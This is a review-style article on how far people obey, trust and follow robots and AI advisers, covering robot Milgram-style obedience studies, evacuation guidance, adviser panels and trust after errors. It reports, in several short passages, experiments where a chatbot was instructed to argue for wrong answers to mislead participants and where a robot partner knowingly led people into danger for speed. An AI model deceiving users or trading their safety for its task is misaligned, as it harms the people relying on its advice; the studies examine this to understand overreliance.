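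Another possibility is that liking matters when a robot asks for a favour or company, while perceived competence matters when it offers a fact. People felt less discomfort with the short robot and answered more of its questions, although it didn't seem more competent. In Merced, people who liked the robot were more likely to follow it, whereas in the drone task, people who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to switch.

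There is some evidence against this explanation. The Nao robot's plea to stay switched on was a request for a favour, but its earlier friendliness had no significant effect on whether people granted it. The balloon game is inconclusive. People with a better impression of the discouraging robot pumped less, but the researchers collected the ratings after the game and combined likability, intelligence and human-likeness into one score.

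Whether the assistant has a physical body doesn't explain the conflicting results well. The trivia and quiz experiments both used assistants without bodies, but their results still differ. Encouragement from a physical robot increased risk-taking in the 2021 study but not in the 2025 study.

Small samples are probably a large part of the problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 45% to 55%, an experiment would need nearly 400 people per group. The height experiment had 22 per group and the kitchen experiment had seven to nine. Experiments that small will miss most modest effects and will tend to overestimate the ones they detect.

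## Whom do people follow when a robot disagrees with a person or another machine?

People don't consistently side with either humans or robots. In one experiment, a robot kept 46% of participants at a tedious job for the full 80 minutes, while a human kept 86%. In another, people gave what they thought were electric shocks as readily when a robot instructed them as when a professor did. When a home robot contradicted a user's memory in a video, 64% of viewers chose the robot's version. Authority seems to help a robot get people to follow its instructions, but it can make the robot's advice less persuasive. When several machines advise the same person, whether they agree matters a lot.

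### Orders from a robot

Research on obedience to robots draws on experiments that Stanley Milgram began at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, and urged them on if they hesitated. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the first version, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 volunteers, of whom 43.6% went to the maximum. Obedience depended partly on how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was. A robot might seem less legitimate than a scientist, but it can easily be consistent.

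*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Participants renamed image files by hand for up to 80 minutes, supervised by either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a 58 cm tall Nao robot with a childlike voice. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, describes the procedure. Participants were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave at any time. If they tried to, the experimenter said, "Please continue. We need more data." If they insisted, the prods grew firmer, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a hidden operator controlled the robot, and sessions ended early if the participant objected five times.

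Participants also protested significantly more to the robot than to the human, according to the literature summary in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*. They argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Many pointed out that they were free to leave but kept renaming files. Some who continued said afterwards that the robot might have been broken.

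The percentages would fit groups as small as 14 people with the human and 13 with the robot. If the groups were that small, the true gap could be anywhere from less than 10 to more than 70 percentage points. The experiment also had no version without prods, so we can't tell how many people would have finished the task if nobody had objected to their leaving.

Participants may have been obeying the people who put the robot in charge. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* compared the robot with a remote-controlled one as well as with a human. The researchers found no effect of how autonomous the robot seemed, and suggest that its apparent authority may matter more. But people might obey both kinds of robot equally if they assume that a human is responsible for each.

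A 2025 experiment at SWPS University in Poland found a smaller gap in obedience. In a similar file-renaming task, 63% of participants obeyed the larger humanoid robot Pepper, compared with 75% who obeyed a human. Those with the robot renamed 224 files on average, 37% fewer than those with the human (355). They also took an average of 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 seconds. At that pace, they would have renamed about 72% fewer files in the same length of time, so a few people who almost stopped working may have raised the average time. People who stay at the desk but barely work are obeying only in a limited sense, but a simple count of who obeyed doesn't separate them from those who kept working normally.

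*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) again used fake electric shocks. Participants had only ten buttons to press because current ethical limits cap the supposed shock at 150 volts. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of 20 people pressed all ten when a robot gave the instructions, as did 18 of 20 when a professor gave them. With obedience this high, a difference would have been hard to detect, and the true gap could be nearly 20 percentage points in either direction.

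The robot matched the human at getting people to hurt a stranger but not at getting them to rename files, which seems odd. The length of the tasks may explain some of the difference. Pressing ten buttons doesn't take long, whereas people renaming files had up to 80 minutes to get bored and decide that the robot couldn't make them stay. If so, people might be more likely to obey a robot in a short emergency than during a long shift, although none of these experiments tested that.

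### A robot against a human

In the obedience experiments, each participant had either a robot or a human in charge, so nobody had to choose between them. Hou and colleagues put participants in a team with both. According to the literature summary in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, participants were significantly more open to influence from whichever of the two had authority. This suggests that a robot in a senior role can have more influence than a human in a junior one, but it doesn't show how much more.

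Sembroski, Fraune and Šabanović (2017) gave people conflicting instructions from a robot and an experimenter. According to the same summary, people were more likely to comply with the robot when they thought it had more authority than the experimenter. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) instead cites the experiment as evidence that people follow a robot's advice mainly when little seems to depend on it. Both accounts could be correct, in which case people might follow a robot with authority in minor disputes but not in important ones.

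The subtitle of the paper by Sembroski and colleagues includes the phrase "human authority", which suggests that they varied the experimenter's status. If so, people may have followed the robot because the experimenter seemed unimportant. That would be weaker evidence of robot authority than if they had followed it over a senior scientist. The robot had no formal authority in the switch-off experiment described earlier, where a third of participants hesitated to obey the experimenter.

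### In charge or there to help

The robot Pepper was less persuasive as an authority figure than as a helper in a University of Toronto experiment, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes the experiment, in which 32 people aged 18 to 41 did memory tasks and puzzles. They gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper ran the experiment alone, calling them into the room and telling them to sit down. For the others, the researcher Shane Saunderson was in charge and introduced Pepper as a helper.

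Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women when it acted as a helper, but about 25% persuasive with men and 45% with women when it acted as the authority. These figures probably describe how far people's answers moved rather than how many people changed any answers, because, according to the article, most people in the authority group followed some of the robot's hints. If each group had equal numbers of men and women, the difference between the sexes is based on eight men and eight women in the authority group. Saunderson suggests that men may have felt threatened, but calls this speculative.

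Saunderson's main explanation is that an authority needs legitimacy, which depends on a sense of shared identity and on trust that it can achieve a common goal. People who had just met Pepper had little reason to feel either. Another possible explanation is that the helper robot had a researcher in the room to vouch for it. People in the other group walked in, looked around for a person and were visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes, and that unease may have made them doubt the robot's suggestions.

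The Toronto result may conflict with the others less than it seems to. Everyone whose experiment Pepper ran stayed to the end, so they accepted its right to run the session, though they accepted few of its answers. Being in charge gives a robot some right to decide when an experiment is over, which is what Cormier and colleagues tested, but it is no reason to think the robot is good at puzzles.

Authority may also matter more when advisers compete. Someone who hears opposite recommendations from a human and a robot has to choose between them, and a formal role gives them an easy way to do so. When the robot is the only adviser, as in Toronto, people don't have to make that choice and may notice only that the robot is bossy.

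Some kinds of authority may be harder for a robot to claim than others. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered, and might not accept its right to punish. Rea, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that people may easily ignore a robot without enough authority when it reminds patients to take medication or enforces rules in public places.

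In an evacuation, "follow me" is both an order and a claim about where the safe exit is. People might be more likely to obey the order when the robot looks official, without finding the claim more believable. This could be why some people follow a robot they don't think is especially intelligent, as apparently happened in Merced.

### A robot against someone's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, tested whether people believe a healthcare robot or a person's memory. They showed 176 online participants a video of a Furhat robot that manages a fictional family's health records. In the video, a user comes home and asks the robot to record a mindfulness session. The robot does so, then says it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers it being due at 5 pm.

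Participants imagined being the user and said when they would take the medication. Most chose the robot's time (113 people, 64%), while 53 (30%) went by the user's memory and ten gave another answer. Wang and colleagues also report that 68% chose the robot's time when those ten answers are excluded.

The participants had watched someone else claim to remember a time, so they weren't doubting their own memories. They had no medicine box to look at and no doctor to call. The experiment therefore shows how people choose between a robot's record and another person's word. They might be more stubborn about a schedule they had followed for months.

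After choosing, participants gave what they thought was the most likely reason for the disagreement. The table shows the four most common kinds of reason.

| Most likely reason | People who gave it | Share who chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user had made a mistake | 63 | 87% |
| The clocks or time zone had changed | 16 | 63% |
| The robot had a fault, wrong information or new settings | 35 | 46% |
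| Somebody else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 34% |

Many people followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference, which Wang and colleagues interpret as overtrust. They suggest that accepting a machine's instructions takes less mental effort than questioning them, especially when the machine seems advanced. They didn't test this explanation, and there are others. A person who blamed the robot's settings might have thought the new settings were correct. People may also have named the most likely reason without being sure of it, or thought that taking a pill an hour early was harmless.

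Suspicion seemed to matter, since people who blamed the robot for the disagreement were about half as likely to follow it as those who blamed the user. But participants chose a time before they explained the disagreement, so some may have picked a reason to fit their choice.

#### Did the robot's explanation help?

In half of the videos, the robot explained the 4 pm time in detail and cited its records, which mentioned an iPad and a family sharing account. In the others, it only stated the time. The explanation changed whom people blamed. Half of those who didn't hear it thought the user had made a mistake, compared with 22% of those who did. The share who thought somebody else had changed the robot's information was 5% without the explanation and 35% with it.

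The share who followed the robot was 69% without the explanation and 59% with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanation didn't measurably influence decisions. But if people who gave the same reason were equally likely to follow the robot with or without the explanation, the change in reasons would lower the share from about 72% to 57%. The actual fall of 10 points is compatible with that, and the experiment was too small to detect such a fall reliably.

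Wang and colleagues also varied how sociable the robot was and found no significant effect on decisions. People who followed the robot rated its performance slightly higher than those who went by the user's memory (4.68 against 4.25 on a scale from 0 to 7), but the difference wasn't significant.

When a household shares a robot, the robot's information may come from another member. A person who seems to be disagreeing with the robot may therefore be disagreeing with a partner who typed in the wrong time, or with someone who changed it deliberately. Wang and colleagues cite concerns that abusers could use home robots in this way.

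### When several machines give advice

In an experiment by Solomon Asch, people answered easy visual questions after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. On average, they went along with the group in 37% of trials. Researchers have since replaced the group with robots. Pusceddu and colleagues cite two experiments in which people conformed to the robots and two in which they didn't.

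#### Two robots

In an experiment by Pusceddu and colleagues, 17 students and researchers each sat between two Furhat robots. In each of 21 rounds, participants chose which of two words better described a set of images, heard each robot's choice, and then confirmed or changed their own. The team had selected images that both words described about equally well.

Across 357 trials, participants switched in 23% of those where both robots disagreed with them (about 15 of 66). When only one robot disagreed, they switched in 3% or 1% of trials, depending on which robot it was (about four of 204 in total).

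One robot's support was therefore almost always enough for people to keep their answer. The experiment doesn't show that two robots are more persuasive than one alone, because nobody worked with a single robot, and when only one robot disagreed, the other agreed with the participant. In the drone task described earlier, people changed their identifications in more than half of their disagreements with a single robot, probably because they were trying to remember a fact and had nobody supporting them.

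There were only 15 switches, so a few easily swayed people could account for much of the result. Neither word was wrong, so the switches weren't mistakes. People took about 1.4 seconds longer to give their final answer when both robots disagreed than when only one did, which may mean they were reconsidering.

One robot related the images to human experience when describing them, while the other mentioned only what was visible. Participants could mostly tell the difference and thought the first robot was more loyal, but they weren't significantly more likely to switch when it disagreed with them.

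#### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba tested larger panels, but their advisers gave text-only advice on a screen, so the results are only a comparison. Participants each made 50 predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would want a second date. Each participant had one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time.

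People made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one in the income task (about 74% against 71%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but the difference was not significant in the reoffending task. Five advisers were no better than three. For panels, the switch rates below measure how often people changed to the majority's answer.

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
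| One adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenter in a panel of five clearly reduced switching in two of the tasks, but the drop in the income task wasn't statistically significant. People became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after split advice from a panel of three. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on switching.

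It can be sensible to take unanimous advice more seriously. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. If their mistakes were also independent of the advisers' mistakes, unanimous advice that contradicted a participant would still be right about 88% of the time.

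The real panels were much less reliable than this in the income task. After disagreeing with three unanimous advisers, people switched 84% of the time but ended up right only 57% of the time. These figures, combined with how often people accepted good advice and resisted bad advice, imply that the panel was right in roughly half of these disagreements. This is probably because the advisers had learned from the same data and so tended to make the same mistakes. People kept a correct answer against unanimous wrong advice only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the panel was split.

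People may also have given too little weight to split panels. If advisers' mistakes are independent, a 2–1 or 3–2 majority is exactly as reliable as one adviser, because the opposing votes cancel out, leaving a majority of one. Yet in every task, people switched less often for a narrow majority than for a single adviser. Different people saw panels of different sizes, so chance could explain some of the gap.

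A group of guide robots could have the same problem as the income panel. If three robots rely on the same out-of-date floor plan, their agreement is no more reliable than one robot's directions, but evacuees would have no quick way to find that out.

### Do people trust machines as much as humans?

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that compared people's responses to humans and to artificial agents, including robots, chatbots and virtual characters. The agents performed as well as the humans they replaced, so the review does not address whether people forgive a robot that performs worse than a human.

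On average, people relied on agents and took risks with them about as much as they did with humans. Across 18 studies, this "behavioural trust" differed by −0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.16 to 0.12. People's stated trust was slightly lower for agents (−0.11), but that difference wasn't significant and the evidence for equality was weaker. Zhou and colleagues put advice-taking in a broader category with behaviours such as matching a partner's movements, so they didn't measure compliance separately. They found almost no difference in that category either (0.00, from −0.10 to 0.09).

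Although the average difference was near zero, results for behavioural trust varied considerably between studies. The human's large advantage in the first file-renaming experiment could therefore be real even if most other tasks show no gap. The review also covers only one-to-one interactions, not disputes in which a human and a robot give opposite advice to the same person.

People rated robots and virtual agents as less competent than equally capable humans (by 0.46 standard deviations), and the gap was larger for physical robots (0.67) than for virtual agents (0.23). A lower opinion of a robot's ability doesn't necessarily make people rely on it less.

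The review's results give no sign that people are generally more willing to hand responsibility to a machine than to another person, which is one proposed reason for following robots. Participants held artificial agents less responsible than humans for what happened (by 0.51 standard deviations) and felt about equally in control of their own actions with either. The difference in responsibility came mainly from online studies of imagined interactions and wasn't significant in the three laboratory studies.

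## What makes people stop following advice that is wrong?

People are most likely to stop following bad advice when they quickly find out that it was bad and are fairly sure of their own answer. A humanoid robot lost more than half of its influence over people's choices when it began interrupting them and arguing illogically. But people who never learned the right answers followed a text-only AI assistant equally often whether it had previously argued for four wrong answers or four right ones. Showing people an AI's confidence in each recommendation helped them reject its low-confidence mistakes, but made them more likely to accept its high-confidence ones.

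### When a robot starts making mistakes

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when a robot that has been good company starts to behave badly. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script.

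Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper. Each session began with a four-minute chat about a subject such as travel or food. The man then imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items. Pepper argued for one he hadn't picked. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change the ranking.

The first two sessions went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the men to repeat themselves and gave illogical reasons for its choices. About half of the men had an expressive Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while the others had one that stayed still.

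Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that the robot's influence score, based on how often people changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The men in the study also reported trusting it less.

Some of this fall may have had nothing to do with trust. Pepper's arguments were worse in the third session, so someone who judged each argument on its merits would have changed their mind less often even if they trusted the robot as much as before. To separate the effect of lost trust from that of worse arguments, researchers could have the robot misbehave during the chat and then give sound advice. Boredom or tiredness might also have contributed in the last session, although Topoglu and colleagues found small effects in the same direction when they varied the order.

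#### Did the expressive robot lose more influence?

The researchers and their universities describe this result differently. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. But four of the researchers write in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) that errors reduced trust and influence with both versions of the robot, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded.

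Drexel University's account helps reconcile these descriptions. Trust fell sharply with both robots, but lower trust was associated with less influence over decisions only for the expressive one. It is therefore safer to conclude that errors reduced both robots' influence than that they reduced the expressive robot's influence more.

The men wore sensors on their foreheads and gave saliva samples. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two brain regions that people use to monitor uncertainty and to work out what others intend. Men with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, trusted the expressive robot less during its errors and followed it less. The researchers think oxytocin acted as a warning signal.

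This explanation is tentative, because it comes from exploratory analyses of correlations in groups of about 25. The participants were all young men who talked to only one model of robot. Nothing was at stake in their choices, and a ranking of paintings has no correct answer, so the result can't show whether people became better at rejecting bad advice.

### Following a robot after its first mistake

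Errors don't always make people follow a robot less. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed three experiments in which people searched buildings with a simulated reconnaissance robot. The robot entered each building first, checked for threats and recommended whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear caused a short delay, but people who met a threat without it "died", which delayed them much longer.

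In one experiment, 148 online workers searched 45 buildings with a robot that always made the same five mistakes. Compliance tended to rise over the mission despite those mistakes. The robot was right in the other 40 buildings, so following it was usually a good decision.

The robot made its first mistake in the sixth building. People who followed its next recommendation also followed a larger share of the remaining 38 than people who didn't, by 19 percentage points (95% range about 12 to 25 points). People's very first choice also predicted their later behaviour, with a gap of about 12 points.

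In another experiment, 198 people searched 24 buildings with a robot that was either always right or wrong 20% of the time. People who followed its first recommendation went on to follow a share of the rest about nine percentage points higher than people who didn't. But the robot's reliability and how it explained itself mattered much more. Together they accounted for 42% of the variation in later compliance, and adding people's first choice raised this only to 45%.

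Reliability was probably the main reason. In the 45-building experiment, every robot made the same mistakes and only the explanations differed. Those differences accounted for just 4% of the variation. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different explanations.

Early choices may predict later ones because they reveal a person's temperament, not because they influence the later choices. In the third experiment, West Point cadets worked with a different robot on each of eight missions. Their first choice still predicted their compliance over the remaining 119 buildings, although the gap was only about four points. A cautious or agreeable temperament would carry over from one robot to the next, but a judgement about the first robot wouldn't obviously do so.

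A questionnaire about people's general willingness to trust others didn't predict compliance in two of the experiments, and in the 45-building one, people who described themselves as more trusting followed the robot slightly less. Watching what people do after an error seems a better way to find those who may be following too readily.

### Was it an error or a choice?

A robot can also knowingly lead someone into danger, for example by choosing a faster route over a safer one. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), people went on a simulated military mission with a virtual human or robot that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, this partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had taken the fastest route despite the risk.

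People rated the partner's ability, its concern for their welfare and its principles. All three ratings recovered when the partner explained that it had made an error, but only the ability rating recovered when it explained that it had chosen the risky route. Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human and robot partners.

This makes sense because a partner that missed one threat may detect the next, while a partner that puts the mission first will probably do so again. But the researchers measured how trustworthy the partner seemed, and people may still follow a robot whose priorities they dislike if it knows the way.

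*Red or Blue Door* (2024) reports an experiment on whether people would follow such a robot. In a virtual-reality maze, 75 people searched a series of rooms with an autonomous drone and could take or ignore its advice in each. The researchers planned to compare the effects of an error and a deliberate choice, but so few people complied that they had to abandon the analysis, which leaves the question open. Unlike the mock fire, though, the experiment shows that people in a simulated mission don't automatically do what a robot recommends.

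People may also find it hard to tell whether a robot gave wrong advice by mistake or on purpose unless it admits to one or the other. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-only experiment in which researchers instructed an AI to mislead people. People who had seen it give four wrong answers thought it almost equally likely that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

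### An assistant that is consistently wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. The adviser was a chatbot with no body, so the results are useful here only as a comparison. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

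On the first four questions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some people saw the correct answer after each discussion, and others never did. The table shows how often people adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question. Those in the "unsure" columns had little confidence in their first answer, and those in the "sure" columns were confident and correct.

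| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure, with feedback | Sure, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | n/a | n/a |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The chatbot's record made a large difference to people who received feedback and no significant difference to those who didn't. The "sure" columns are the better test, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The two "unsure" columns come from experiments they ran at different times.

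People without feedback still noticed some of the chatbot's errors. In the experiment with unsure participants, the first four questions were ones they had answered confidently. When the chatbot disagreed with them on these, they adopted its answer 53% of the time if it was always wrong, compared with 83% if it was always right. They also said afterwards that the always-wrong chatbot had made more errors. But they still followed it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep some of their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

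Even people who received feedback often followed an adviser they distrusted. Unsure participants who had seen the chatbot get four out of four answers wrong rated their willingness to rely on it at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its next answer.

A good record added little to people's initial willingness to follow the chatbot. In the fourth experiment, people adopted its answer in 83% of disagreements on the first question, before they knew anything about its accuracy. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that people lose it only when they see evidence of mistakes. However, participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose.

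### Why do errors matter in some experiments but not others?

#### Finding out

People can't react to an error they don't know about. Participants in the drone experiments described earlier never learned whether the robot was right, and they kept deferring to it. Someone following a robot out of a burning building may likewise not discover that an exit is blocked until they reach it.

But knowing about an error isn't always enough, since people in the mock fire followed a robot that they had seen get lost.

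#### Relevance

An error should matter more if it suggests that the next piece of advice will also be wrong. The robot in the online maze failed at a task and then offered to do the same task again, whereas the one in the mock fire had only taken a wrong turn on the way to a meeting. A volunteer could reasonably think that its installers had programmed the fire exits more carefully than the route to a conference room.

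In the experiment by Salem and colleagues, a home robot's mistakes mattered less than what it asked people to do. A robot that plays the wrong music may be incompetent, but that has little bearing on whether to throw away a letter when it asks. The relevance of a robot's mistakes doesn't fully explain whether people follow it, however. In Merced, the robot got lost twice in the building, and most people still followed it when the emergency began.

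#### Time to recover

After an error, a robot can rebuild its reputation if it has time to give more good advice. The reconnaissance robot was right in 35 of the 39 buildings that followed its first mistake, which may be why compliance didn't collapse. Pepper's errors all came in its last session, so it had no chance to do this.

People also need time to think about what the error means, and users of the online maze had more time than volunteers in the mock fire. None of these experiments varied only the time between the error and the next decision, so it is unclear how much that time matters.

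#### The cost of ignoring the robot

An error changes what people do only if it makes the robot seem worse than the alternative. In the chatbot experiments, people who were unsure of their own answer had little to lose by switching to the chatbot's. After the chatbot had given four wrong answers, with clear feedback, 61% of them still switched, compared with 21% of people who were sure.

The consequences of a mistake also matter. In an invented version of the reconnaissance task, putting on the gear takes 10 seconds, and a person who meets a threat without it loses 200 seconds. People should then wear the gear whenever the chance of a threat is above 5%. They should still obey every warning from the robot even if only half are right. But if a threat is present in 10% of the buildings it declares safe, they should ignore its assurances and wear the gear anyway.

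A single compliance rate would hide the difference between obeying warnings and trusting assurances. Someone who obeys every warning and ignores every assurance is responding sensibly to the harm each kind of error could do, though their compliance may look half-hearted. In a fire, people could die by following a robot to a locked door or by refusing to follow it and walking into smoke.

### Do warnings and explanations help?

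#### Warnings

Jones and colleagues warned all participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. Without feedback, people who were unsure still adopted its answers about 90% of the time. The robot in the drone experiments also told participants that it could be wrong, but they still deferred to it in most disagreements.

People therefore often still rely too much on advice after a general warning. The warning may still have some effect, but neither the drone experiments nor the chatbot experiments could measure it, because everyone in them was warned. The drone experiments tested a warning with a robot, but neither set of experiments gave people a deadline for their final decision.

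A warning that some of the advice will be wrong is also hard to act on, because people don't know which advice to doubt. They have to either be more suspicious of all of it or carry on as before.

#### Stated accuracy and confidence

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of telling people when to doubt an AI. The researchers had 272 people judge whether 40 strangers earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI had no body, and the researchers report no deadline, although the median participant finished the session, including 10 practice questions and a survey, in about 15 minutes.

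Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation, which was right 80% of the time, either by itself or with one of three additions:

- a statement before they started that the AI was 80% accurate
- the AI's confidence in each recommendation
- the AI's accuracy for similar people, along with its overall accuracy

The AI made eight mistakes. For four of them, the displayed confidence or accuracy was below 80%, which correctly signalled doubt, but for the other four it was misleadingly high. The table shows how each addition changed the odds that people would follow the AI, compared with seeing only its recommendation. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled.

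| Addition | Correct advice | Wrong advice, high confidence | Wrong advice, low confidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 79.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 1.32 | 1.31 (not significant) | 1.38 (not significant) | 79.6% |
| Confidence | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 | 82.5% |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 | 81.5% |

A change in odds can look larger than the matching change in probability. If someone would otherwise follow confident wrong advice 80% of the time, multiplying the odds by 2.79 raises that to 92%. If they would otherwise follow hesitant wrong advice 60% of the time, multiplying the odds by 0.61 lowers that to 48%.

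Telling people the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made them follow it a little more, whether it was right or wrong, and the average score hardly changed. The figure was the same for every recommendation, so it couldn't help anyone spot a bad one.

Displaying the AI's confidence helped people choose between good and bad advice. They followed correct advice more often and low-confidence mistakes less often, and their average score was higher than the 78.0% scored by people who worked alone or the 80% they would have got by copying the AI every time. But they were also more likely to accept mistakes shown with high confidence. Confidence ratings are useful only if the AI's confidence is usually lower when it is wrong. If more of its mistakes had come with high confidence, the display could have done more harm than good.

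Participants also learned whether they were right after every decision, so they could learn how far to trust the figures. People meeting a robot for the first time in an emergency would have to take its stated confidence at face value.

#### Accounts of an AI's weaknesses

The figure for similar people was meant to show that the AI could identify its own weaknesses. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict the AI's errors and used it to sort people into groups. They conclude that the figure helped users calibrate their trust slightly better than the AI's confidence did, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

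Participants also learned very little about the AI's weaknesses, because they saw only a percentage, with no reason for it. The researchers had considered showing how the second model reached its predictions, but decided it would overwhelm people. A robot that said "I haven't checked these stairs since the alarm" would give an evacuee something more specific to act on, but Behzad and colleagues tested a different remedy.

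#### Explanations

An explanation can help people spot a bad argument, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues compared conversations with the chatbot to a message that gave only an answer. On the fifth question, where the advice was always wrong, people adopted it 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after a message.

Conversation seems more helpful on the first four questions, where some people received correct advice. When advice contradicted them, people without feedback who could discuss the question accepted 81% of correct advice and 48% of wrong advice. Those who received only a message accepted 25% of correct advice and 32% of wrong advice. The chatbots' arguments made both kinds of advice more persuasive, especially correct advice. This analysis was exploratory, and the correct and wrong advice came from chatbots with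 different track records.

Researchers have tested explanations with robots too. The reconnaissance robots showed some participants their confidence levels or sensor readings, but Gurney and colleagues don't report the effect of each explanation separately. Participants in those missions lost time when they made mistakes but had no stated deadline. In the home-robot experiment by Wang and colleagues, an explanation changed whom people blamed for a disagreement but didn't clearly change whose advice they took.

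Urgency could make explanations less useful. Conversations in the first chatbot experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, which may be too long to wait in a smoky corridor. A short explanation might still persuade people without giving them time to find the flaw.

#### Apologies and good manners

A robot's explanation or apology for a mistake is usually meant to restore trust. This helps if people have become too suspicious, but is harmful if the robot is still unreliable. In the mission used by Kox and colleagues, the partner's explanation that it had failed to detect the threat restored people's ratings of its ability but did not improve its sensors.

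Politeness may have less effect. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* used robots that didn't look human and found that people considered incorrect behaviour the least trustworthy. It relied on questions about trust and did not measure trust in several dimensions, so the result doesn't show whether people would have kept following a polite robot.

### What if people become too suspicious?

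A remedy that makes people follow a robot's advice less often will also make them reject good advice, unless it helps them tell good advice from bad. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) notes that people who trust a system too little may waste effort monitoring it, refuse to use it or even switch it off when it could help them.

In the first chatbot experiment, a bad record made people more suspicious of the chatbot's advice but not more selective, so they also rejected correct advice. On the fifth question, the chatbot was right for about half of the participants, whatever its earlier record. The published figures imply that people who had seen it get every earlier question wrong accepted roughly half of its correct advice and three quarters of its wrong advice. Those who had seen it get every earlier question right accepted nearly all of both. Only 37 people were in the always-wrong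 group, so the gap between correct and wrong advice could be due to chance.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that make this kind of problem easier to see. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, some people discussed the questions with the chatbot and others with another participant, who was told to argue for an assigned answer. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed and was right about half the time.

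| | Chatbot | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance, or its human equivalent (share of correct advice accepted) | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Relative self-reliance (share of wrong advice rejected) | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Implied final accuracy, starting from 50% | 57.5% | 66% |

The chatbot was more persuasive, but people made better decisions with the human advisers. They missed some good advice from humans but avoided much more bad advice. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to argue for something they believe is false, which would make a human's bad advice easier to recognise.

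Suppose a stern warning halved the chance that people would accept the chatbot's advice, whether it was right or wrong. By these figures, they would accept 39% of correct advice and reject about 69% of wrong advice. Anyone who measured only overreliance would consider the warning a success and miss the drop in acceptance of correct advice.

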